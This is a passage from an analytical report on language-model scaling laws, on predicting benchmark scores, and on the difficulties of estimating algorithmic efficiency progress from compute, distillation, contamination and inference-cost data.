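4. Put the predicted task loss into that curve and read off the accuracy.

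On average, the predicted scores were 3.8 points off for the smaller target and 4.2 points off for the larger. On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the error was under 2 points for both targets. The table gives relative errors for five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Error in task loss, 7B model | Error in score, 7B model | Error in score, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
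| HellaSwag (everyday scenes to complete) | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.3% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

An accurate loss prediction does not guarantee an accurate score prediction. On OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, the predicted loss was nearly right but the predicted score was far off. The reverse was true on CommonsenseQA. Bhagia and colleagues found that prediction errors were largest on benchmarks where a small model's results fluctuated across the last few training checkpoints, so a developer can identify many of the unreliable benchmarks in advance.

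An average error of 4 points is good enough for planning a training run, but less so for estimating a model's compute from its score. On the invented curve above, overestimating a score by 4 points inflates the compute estimate by a factor of 1.6 at 60 per cent and 2.8 at 85 per cent. The forecasts were also easier to make because the small and large models shared an architecture and a data mixture. An analyst comparing two companies' models has to assume that one curve from loss to score fits both.

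### Why multiple-choice scores are erratic

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty of predicting benchmark scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the right answer, while accuracy also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the alternatives.

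Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on a four-choice question. It answers correctly if it assigns 0.2 to each of the other three choices, but wrongly if it assigns 0.5 to one of them, even though its loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

The team measured how strongly results on single questions correlate with training compute across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, the share fell to about 40 per cent, and scoring the answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Larger models tend to give more probability to both the right answer and plausible wrong ones, but for a given probability on the right answer, the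 probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this noise does not cancel out over a whole benchmark. When probability shifts from one wrong answer to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right one. The Brier score, a graded alternative to right-or-wrong marking, has the same problem because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. They suggest that predicting the probability of each wrong answer separately might help, but had not shown that it works.

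### Fitting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic about whole benchmarks. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, most of them at 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted their formula directly to accuracy, without using loss. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On the same data, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0 per cent, against 6.4 and 6.7 per cent for two versions of the two-step method. They think the two-step method does worse because errors in the predicted loss grow when the second curve converts that loss into a score.

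In a fuller breakdown by benchmark, the direct formula's error averages 4.7 per cent and ranges from 0.6 per cent on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 13.4 per cent on LBPP, a programming test.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, in a single step, their average error was over 30 points. But they were extrapolating much further, to targets with about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model, and many of their small models were too weak to show much of the curve. Krajewski and colleagues stayed within a factor of 7 and dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Their result shows that a direct fit can work well over short extrapolations. Whether it would still beat the two-step method at 200 times the compute is an open question.

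They also extended the formula to other splits between size and data:

−ln Q′ = A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the Chinchilla formula without the loss floor, fitted to benchmark scores. Its average error was 6.4 per cent on runs larger than those used for the fit or trained at 160 tokens per parameter. In principle it gives an optimal ratio of tokens to parameters for each benchmark, so an analyst could adjust for overtraining without first converting a score into a loss.

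Such a curve applies to only one training recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4's web pages alone, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on maths and code stayed at chance however much compute they used. An analyst could not estimate compute from those maths scores, which reflected only how little maths the training data contained.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) borrows instead from educational testing. Its model gives every question two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. This addresses a weakness of all the curves above, which treat a benchmark as a single unit although its overall score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. (Capability indices, which combine several benchmarks into one score, are another response to the limits of a single test.)

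### The best split depends on the skill

The Chinchilla optimum minimizes loss averaged over all the test text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested whether individual skills have the same optimum. They drew isoFLOP curves at nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, using the loss on correct answers from 19 datasets. Some datasets test factual knowledge and others test code, which the team used as a stand-in for reasoning.

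At a fixed compute budget, the best model for knowledge questions had more parameters and fewer training tokens than the best model for code. The team formed this hypothesis on one group of datasets and confirmed it on a held-out group.

The difference might only have reflected their training mixture, which was 58 per cent knowledge-rich documents and 20 per cent code. To check, the team varied those shares at the smallest budget. A larger share of relevant text raised the best model size for each skill, but knowledge still needed more parameters than code when the shares were equal. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model has to store facts more or less one by one, while code has more regularities that the model can compress.

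The choice of validation text can therefore change the estimated optimal model size. The estimate varied between validation sets by more than 30 per cent at the smallest budget and by more than 10 per cent at the three largest. A 30 per cent increase in size at fixed compute lowers the number of tokens per parameter by about 40 per cent. However, a model near the optimum then needs only about 2 per cent more compute to reach the same loss, according to the formula with η = 1/6.

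The shift matters more for heavily overtrained models. If knowledge questions had an optimum of 12 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the same formula would raise Llama 3 8B's adjustment factor from 4.8 to about 6.8. A small overtrained model may therefore do worse on factual questions than a larger model with the same overall loss. The shift was smaller at larger compute budgets, and Roberts and colleagues measured loss on the answers rather than accuracy, so these figures only illustrate the direction and possible size of the effect.

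### Overtraining and fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a model before release, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. The published score often comes from the fine-tuned model, while the scaling law describes the model before fine-tuning.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that very long pretraining can make a model adapt less well, an effect it calls catastrophic overtraining. The effect occurred in several pretrained models of different sizes and architectures. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that the damage is worst when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from the pretraining text, and may then be unavoidable even with techniques that limit how far fine-tuning changes the model. How the severity varies with the optimiser, data and training objective remains open.

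If the effect is common among released models, a falling pretraining loss does not reliably predict a higher final score. A small model trained on trillions of extra tokens could match a larger model's loss and still score lower after fine-tuning. Comparing final scores would then make the overtrained model's methods look worse than they are, even after adjusting for loss.

### Training on the test task

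Newer models may also score higher because their developers prepared them for the kind of question in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They distinguish it from training on the test questions themselves and regard it as legitimate or at least unavoidable. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text, and others choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results.

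"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, none of which had gone through a separate fine-tuning stage. It grouped the models by whether they were released before or after November 2023, about when technical reports began to mention pretraining practices that may prepare models for benchmark tasks. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

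The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After this, the remaining difference between newer and older models was small and not statistically significant. The team also compared the best scores at each level of compute before and after the cut-off date. Fine-tuning every model on the same data shrank the improvement in these scores to about a sixth of its original size.

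Older models gained far more from the extra training than newer ones, and some rose from chance to well above it. Two further experiments support the explanation. When the team fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, those copies outscored the rest by about as much as the newer models had.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually run without listing the options, and the most probable continuation counts as the model's answer. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but they had a large one when the team listed the options, as in MMLU. When the team removed the options from MMLU, the newer models lost their advantage there. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU was therefore skill at answering multiple-choice questions rather than additional knowledge.

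This can badly distort an estimate of efficiency. The maths fine-tuning used about 200 million tokens, repeated three times, for a total equal to 0.03 per cent of the tokens in a 2-trillion-token training run. An analyst who converts the 19-point gap into pretraining compute would credit newer methods with a large saving, even though the older models could have achieved most of the gain with very little extra training.

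Some of that gain is real progress. People who use a model for maths benefit from its training on maths, and finding good material for that training is a research achievement. But the gain is narrow, like InstructGPT's improvement at following instructions, and we can infer little from it about how much compute a developer could save on abilities in general.

The result is also consistent with improved training methods, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues controlled for actual compute without adjusting for how it was split between model size and data, and newer models tend to be more overtrained. They found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute. Llama 2 70B has about 29 tokens per parameter and needs almost no adjustment, whereas Llama 3 8B has an adjustment factor of 5.5 with the corrected Chinchilla coefficients. If the two models are equally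 capable, Meta's later methods were about six times as efficient by that calculation, or about three times with the original coefficients. One pair of models isn't enough to establish the size of the gain, but it shows how methods can improve without raising scores at equal compute.

The study's two main benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, were the most influential of 2022 to 2024. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects on five harder benchmarks and in 36 chat and instruction-tuned models. But their remedy is difficult to apply to closed models, and many newer tasks may have too little suitable training material to prepare every model equally.

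### Contamination

Hoffmann and colleagues worried about test leakage, also called contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them appear in the training data. It usually inflates newer models' scores more than older models', because training data can only include benchmarks that were public when the developer collected it.

Memorising test questions is probably not the main reason for the gaps that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. Nearly all the models they studied, old and new, came out after MMLU and GSM8K, so the older models could have memorised the questions too. A model that had memorised questions from ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag should also have had an advantage in the original format, but newer models had no advantage there.

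Developers can screen their own training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and questions with the same meaning. Outsiders can rarely repeat such a check because most developers keep their training data private. Their safest test is a benchmark published after a model's training data was collected, but older models may not have published scores on a benchmark that new.

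## What training compute figures leave out

To compare models, an analyst needs to know how much compute went into each one as well as its benchmark score. Developers often don't disclose the compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and even a good estimate usually covers only the main training run.

### Estimating compute from outside

If a developer publishes a model's size and its number of training tokens, outsiders can apply the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. If either number is secret, they can work from the hardware instead:

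C ≈ chips × training time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, train a model for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The run takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If utilisation could be from 30 to 50 per cent, the estimate ranges from 1.6 to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an outsider may be just as unsure of the number of chips and days.

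Epoch AI publishes a database of training compute estimates and grades each one by confidence. Scher used it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's study of catch-up progress. For each ability level, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. Using only the estimates graded "confident" or "likely", he found that the compute needed fell by a median of 16× a year across the ability levels. The median was 13× with only the "confident" estimates and 70× with all of them.

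The rates for levels with few models changed the most. When Scher included every estimate, one level began with Grok 4, an xAI model trained with a great deal of compute, and the fitted line fell nearly 700-fold in nine weeks, a rate of more than 10¹⁶× a year. When he excluded the less certain estimates, the rate for the same level was 2× a year. He gave this level no weight in his average.

### Why errors raise the estimated rate

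Errors in compute estimates bias an analysis that looks for the model that used the least compute at each performance level. A later model whose compute is underestimated can wrongly appear to set a new minimum, while one whose compute is overestimated drops out of the calculation. The errors would largely cancel out if every model counted equally.

The table assumes that several models reach the same ability in one year using exactly the same training compute, so methods have not improved. It shows how far the lowest compute estimate would typically fall below the first one. A typical error means one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are assumed to be independent.

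| Models at the level | Apparent fall, typical error of 2× | Apparent fall, typical error of 3× |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 3 | 1.8× | 2.5× |
| 10 | 2.9× | 5.4× |
| 20 | 3.7× | 7.8× |

With ten models and errors of a factor of 2, an analyst would report almost threefold progress in a year without any.

An early version of Scher's analysis used Epoch AI's entries without correction and gave a trend of about 200× a year. A couple of models with wrong entries, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, had determined that trend. After he checked the most influential models and corrected several figures, his weighted average fell to about 60×. Such a check mostly finds compute figures that are too low, because a later model whose figure is too high doesn't end up on the trend line, so nobody has a reason to check it.

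The first model at a level is an exception, because an error in its compute figure can raise or lower the rate. Even a correct figure can mislead if that model used compute unusually inefficiently. Grok 3 was the first in Scher's data to score 45 on the index he used, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band with far less estimated compute. As Scher notes, algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Removing Grok 3 reduces the rate at that level from 4.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, which is still hard to believe.

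Leaving out models that have no compute estimate can also distort the result. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly took less compute, so including it would probably have lowered the starting point and the rate. If the missing model is instead a recent one that took little compute, the estimated rate is too low.

### Post-training and reinforcement learning

Most compute figures cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely.

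When a model trains on its own attempts at a task, generating the attempts takes only a third as much arithmetic as learning from them, but chips work far more slowly when they generate text. At the speeds *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* assumes, generating an attempt takes about 17 times as much chip time as learning from it. Developers can narrow the gap by generating many attempts at once. Still, an analyst who applies an ordinary utilisation figure to the chip time of such a run will overestimate its FLOP.

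The evidence on post-training's share of compute is poor. Scher believes post-training compute is less than 10 per cent of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models in his data, but he gives no evidence and names Grok 4 as an exception. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that too little data on post-training was public to work out a trend, and that no existing estimate of efficiency progress fully captured improvements in post-training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin and adds that developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o1 and o3, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

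If post-training accounts for 10 per cent of a model's training compute, leaving it out hardly matters. But if a recent model's post-training took as much compute as its pretraining, and an older model's took almost none, leaving it out would exaggerate the gain in efficiency by a factor of 2, or 1.4 per year if the models are two years apart. The gain would look too large because post-training improves the recent model's score, but the compute it used isn't counted.

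### Distillation and synthetic data

A developer who distils a large model into a small one normally reports only the compute used to train the small model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and its training took 3 per cent as much compute. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, so training both took 103 per cent of the compute used for BERT alone.

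Running the larger model can also take a lot of compute. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes the training text for a model with 8 billion, and the small model reads each token once. The large model performs 2 × 400 billion operations to write each token, and the small one performs 6 × 8 billion to train on it, so writing the text takes about 17 times as much compute as the training run that the developer reports. This doesn't include the compute used to train the large model. The ratio is higher if the developer discards much of the generated text and lower if several small models share it.

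Outsiders often can't tell which models were trained on text that other models wrote. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, think many recent models learned partly from such synthetic data, but they could not establish how much. Even frontier models may be partly distilled. The paper mentions the possibility that OpenAI trained o3 partly on GPT-4.5's output.

### Whether to count distilled models

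In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues exclude the models they could identify as distilled, because they want to know how a model's ability depends on the compute of its own final training run. They measure how quickly ability rises with compute within a family of models, then use that slope to convert later gains into compute. If the small models in a family had learned from the largest, they would be better than their own compute explains, so the slope would look too shallow and the method would overestimate the compute equivalent of later gains.

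Scher considers the exclusion unprincipled for catch-up progress, because developers who are catching up will by default use existing models to generate training data, as sources for distillation, and even to help with engineering. He accepts that this depends on access to those models, and cites a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

The disagreement is mostly about which question to answer. In the BERT example, a developer who already has BERT needs 3 units of compute, plus the compute to run BERT during distillation. A developer without BERT might need about 103. The first figure is better for estimating how soon an ability will spread while capable models are open to all, and something closer to the second is better if their owners restrict access. Neither figure is much use for measuring frontier progress, because a company at the frontier has no better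 model to learn from.

When Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with distilled models included, the central estimate went from about 6× to about 5× a year, although the averages they print for the second version imply about 6×. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because both estimates follow the most capable models of their time, and distilled models are usually weaker and cheaper versions of those. The rates also barely changed when they looked at the models with the most ability for their compute, where distilled models should be more prominent. But if undisclosed distilled models remained in the main dataset, the two versions of the analysis differ less than they seem to.

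### Computation at the time of answering

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and their scores tend to rise with the number of steps. A developer can therefore reach a given score with less training and more computation per question. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting but counted only training compute, which makes recent models look more efficient than they would if computation per question were also counted.

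In one of Scher's comparisons, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with an eleventh of the training compute (7.8 × 10²³ FLOP against 8.6 × 10²⁴). But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the same set of benchmarks, while the older model generated 8.5 million. At the prices Scher considers most representative, running the benchmarks cost $38 with the newer model, about 11 times the $3.40 it cost with the older one.

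The two models compare differently on computation than on price. The newer model has about 3 billion active parameters, so at 2 operations per parameter per token it used roughly a third as much computation as the older one, even though it generated seven times as many tokens. Scher also expects it to cost less to serve per token than its price suggests. In this pair, most of the apparent tradeoff between training and inference compute comes from providers' prices.

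In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the rise in benchmark scores was associated with higher spending on answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they looked at models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On the overall trend, scores would rise from 50 to 79 per cent in a year, but only to 66 per cent with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. Controlling for price made less difference for competition mathematics and software engineering. It made no difference among the seven models that set new records on GPQA-Diamond, but seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

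Scher is not very concerned about leaving this cost out because he is mainly interested in dangerous abilities. He cites work in which a model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. An attacker can easily pay that, so what matters is whether the model can do the task at all. The argument is weaker when a company runs a task millions of times or when a single answer is very expensive. Gundlach and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 run of o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which cost about $3,000 per task at the highest setting.

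More computation per question can't always replace training. Epoch AI argues that it often takes fewer resources than further training to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, but that reinforcement learning also lets the model do tasks it previously could not do with outputs of any length. Reinforcement learning does this largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs well, so more training can also lead to more computation per answer.

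### Measuring price instead

The price of completing a benchmark includes the cost of running the model to answer the questions, and outsiders can observe it more easily than training compute. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, using archived price pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell. The table shows the factor by which this price fell each year for models on the price-performance frontier, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

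| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Any company can host an open-weight model, which keeps its price close to the cost of running it. Shrinking profit margins should therefore explain less of the fall in open-weight prices. Dividing the yearly fall in those prices by the yearly fall in hardware costs leaves a factor of about 3, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better data and distillation.

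That figure applies only to the frontier. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and after the hardware adjustment there was no progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed or abilities the benchmark doesn't test. Selecting the cheapest models may also exaggerate the trend, as it does with training compute, although posted prices and token counts contain smaller errors.

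The 3× is a different quantity from the yearly fall in training compute, though the two numbers can be similar. Meta trained Llama 3 8B far beyond the compute-optimal ratio, spending more on training to make the model cheaper to run. This counts as progress if we measure price, but as waste if we measure training compute.

Prices per token can fall much faster than prices per task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but a model writes five times as many tokens to finish a task, the price of the task only halves.

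A broader measure shows prices falling much more slowly, even per token. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used thousands of posted prices and a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks to estimate how the price of a model of given capability changed from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, it fell by about 40 per cent a year, a factor of 1.7, with an interval from 10 to 59 per cent. This estimate covers the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the lowest prices over a mostly earlier period. Existing models' prices hardly changed, and the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

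The result depends on the capability scale. With one treatment of measurement error, Zhu found a yearly factor of 2.4. Removing six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination reduced it to 1.5 but barely changed the ranking of the models. This is possible because the rate depends on the distances between models on the scale, which can change even if their order doesn't.

Zhu has withdrawn the result on the price of a completed task that appeared in the paper's first version. It relied on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The revised estimates of the yearly change in the logarithm of the price range from −0.58 to +0.79, and every interval includes zero. Emberson and Roodman (2026) of Epoch AI, whose work Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.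 Zhu's data can't test that estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

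## Estimating efficiency progress with a scaling law and a time trend

The simplest way to turn compute and performance figures for many models into a yearly rate of progress is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute that reaches it. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet's accuracy on images and found that the compute required fell 44-fold in seven years. Even in this controlled comparison, the result depends on training details. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes over the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the reduction would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the later designs, which often raised the measured reduction by a factor of 2 to 4 but hardly changed their final accuracy.

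### The choice of threshold

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that the level of performance can matter far more than these details for image classifiers. The paper measures accuracy by a classifier's first guess only. AlexNet gets about 63 per cent by that measure, compared with 79.1 per cent when any of five guesses may be right. The last column converts the paper's halving times into yearly factors.

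| Accuracy to reach | Time for the required compute to halve | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

Early designs can reach an easy threshold with moderately more compute, so better methods seem to have saved little. The same designs might need any amount of compute to match the best recent classifiers, so the estimated saving there has no upper limit. Nearly all of the tenfold range in halving times comes from the last row, where the threshold is close to the best accuracy anyone had achieved. The halving time falls by less than a third as the threshold rises from 60 to 84 per cent. This fits what Hernandez and Brown found when they repeated their analysis at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later and better classifier, and got a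 doubling time of 17 months instead of 16. The task made a bigger difference, as they found a 61-fold saving in three years for machine translation, or a doubling every six months.

Estimates for language models show a similar spread. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. They found that the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher.

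Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a threshold by fitting one formula to the results of over a hundred image classifiers. In their formula, the error rate falls with more compute, more training images and later dates. They estimated that better methods halve the compute needed every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months.

### Adding a time trend to the loss formula

Ho and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. The analysis needs each model's parameter count, training data, release date and perplexity, which they had for 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss can be calculated directly from it. The test texts were two sets of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and the older Penn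 Treebank.

Their starting point is the Chinchilla loss formula, with N and D replaced by effective quantities:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. A model released later behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has.

With N held fixed, N_eff doubles when g_N × t reaches ln 2, so its doubling time is T_N = ln 2/g_N. In the same way, T_D = ln 2/g_D. Effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, which equals C × e^((g_N + g_D) × t). The two growth rates add up, and the doubling time of effective compute is

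T_C = ln 2/(g_N + g_D) = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D).

The time trend enters the size term as e^(−α × g_N × t), so the fit estimates α and the product α × g_N. Dividing the product by α gives the growth rate g_N. Ho and colleagues estimate growth rates of 0.004/0.068 = 0.06 a year for parameters and 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 a year for data, so effective parameters double every 12 years and effective data every 9 months. Together, these rates give a doubling time of 8.7 months for effective compute.

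The published estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimate is the median over repeated fits to random resamples of the models. It is equivalent to the required compute falling by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

The sum of the two growth rates is estimated much more precisely than either rate. Neither rate differs significantly from zero, and resamples that give a high value for one give a low value for the other. Epoch AI adds that when the fitting procedure is changed slightly, most of the estimated gain sometimes comes from parameters instead of data. Reading much into the individual rates would be a mistake in any case because, taken literally, they imply that the best number of tokens per parameter for a given loss falls by more than half every year.

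### Ninety versions of the formula

To choose a formula, Ho and colleagues compared 15 specifications, each with six strengths of a penalty that keeps coefficients small. The specifications differed in which coefficients could vary between test texts, whether progress acted on parameters, data or both, and whether the exponents could change. The team left out one model at a time, fitted each version to the rest and predicted the missing model's loss. They chose a version with separate values of A and B for each test text but the same exponents and growth rates for all. It explains about 91 per cent of the variation in the held-out losses.

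The central estimate moves little under most other choices.

| Analysis | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Ten best versions pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Loss floor estimated from the data | 8.8 months | 4.2 to 18.7 |
| Vocabulary size included | 8.0 months | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| Correlation between models from one paper included | 8.1 months | 2.9 to 13.8 |
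| All tokens processed counted as data, including repeats | 3.5 months | 1.4 to 20.9 |

In the last row, Ho and colleagues dropped about 90 models for which they didn't know the number of epochs. When they assumed a single epoch for those models instead, the estimate went back up to 9.1 months.

Predicting held-out losses is a limited test because compute and data grew while methods improved, so a formula can predict the next model's loss well and still attribute the effect of one to another. The time trend also includes anything else that changed with the date, so better training text counts as progress in methods, as does the ability to use more of the preceding text when predicting a token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60 per cent as large as the reduction from all the measured algorithmic progress.

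### The 22,000-fold estimate

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods were worth about 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. It uses the pooled estimate of the doubling time from the ten best versions, and over nine years a small change in the doubling time makes a large difference. A doubling time of 8.4 months gives a factor of about 7,400, and the ends of the 95 per cent interval give factors of about 190 and 17 million.

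The dataset can't directly confirm the total, because it contains no direct example of a saving of even 10,000-fold. This is partly because nobody trained the methods of 2014 with a modern budget. Ho and colleagues also warn that the extrapolation ignores the possibility that savings depend on scale. For example, older recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, can be more efficient than transformers at small budgets. In later retraining experiments, Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of a total saving of this size to improvements that save more as compute grows.

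The transformer is the largest single innovation that Ho and colleagues tried to measure. They estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), which equals about two years of efficiency progress at the trend rate. But they attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language modelling to larger models and datasets, and only 5 to 40 per cent to better methods. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years.

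### What the Chinchilla formula leaves to the time trend

Parameters and data enter the formula separately, so a better split between them can lower the predicted loss independently of the time trend. In a formula based on compute alone, the gain from replacing Gopher's token-to-parameter ratio with Chinchilla's would appear as progress over time.

Ho and colleagues tried such a formula. It gave doubling times of 1 to 5 months, but its exponent for compute was only 0.004 and its prediction error was about 15 times that of the preferred version. Guessing the average loss for every model would have been more accurate than this formula, judging by the share of variation that the preferred version explains. The fit probably failed, so the gap between these doubling times and 8.4 months is weak evidence about the effect of the split.

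The exponents determine how much of the effect the separate terms for parameters and data capture. The fitted exponents are 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data, far below the values of about 0.35 and 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla fit. With Ho and colleagues' exponents, a model whose tokens per parameter are off by a factor of 20 needs only about 13 per cent more compute than an optimal one to reach the same loss, compared with about twice as much under the corrected Chinchilla exponents. Most of the benefit of the Chinchilla split therefore ends up in the time trend or in the unexplained variation. The error can't be large, because a two- to fourfold gain is only one or two of the roughly 13 doublings that a doubling time of 8.4 months implies over nine years.

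Ho and colleagues think the small exponents reflect the range of their data. Most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where their curve and the Chinchilla curve have similar slopes. Another likely reason is that their preferred version has no floor, and a power law fitted to the total loss is flatter than one fitted to the reducible loss. They consider this less important because adding a floor didn't change the exponents or the doubling time much. But the floor they estimated was close to zero on all three test texts, which would mean the text is almost perfectly predictable, so we can't tell from this check how a realistic floor would affect the results.

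The formula was also designed for dense transformers, while more than half of the 231 models have other architectures, mostly recurrent networks. Using separate exponents for transformers did not improve the predictions. When Ho and colleagues excluded transformers, they estimated a doubling time of 8.8 months, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no progress.

A more consequential assumption is that the exponents stay fixed over time. Better methods then have the same effect as multiplying everyone's compute by a factor that depends only on the date, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls at the same rate whatever that loss is. Erdil and Besiroglu had found that the rate depends on the loss chosen, but a formula with fixed exponents gives a single rate because it assumes otherwise.

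Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the exponents change over time and found that they hardly did. However, their published formula for these versions adds a multiple of the logarithm of the year to each exponent. That logarithm rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, and the fitted multiples were between 0.001 and 0.01. If the team's code also used calendar years, the exponents could barely change, and the test is weak evidence against scale-dependent gains.

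### When budgets depend on methods

The time trend also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that this is implausible, and that developers choose their compute budgets after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. If budget and method quality are correlated, positively or negatively, the fit will misestimate the effect of compute, and therefore how much progress is due to better methods.

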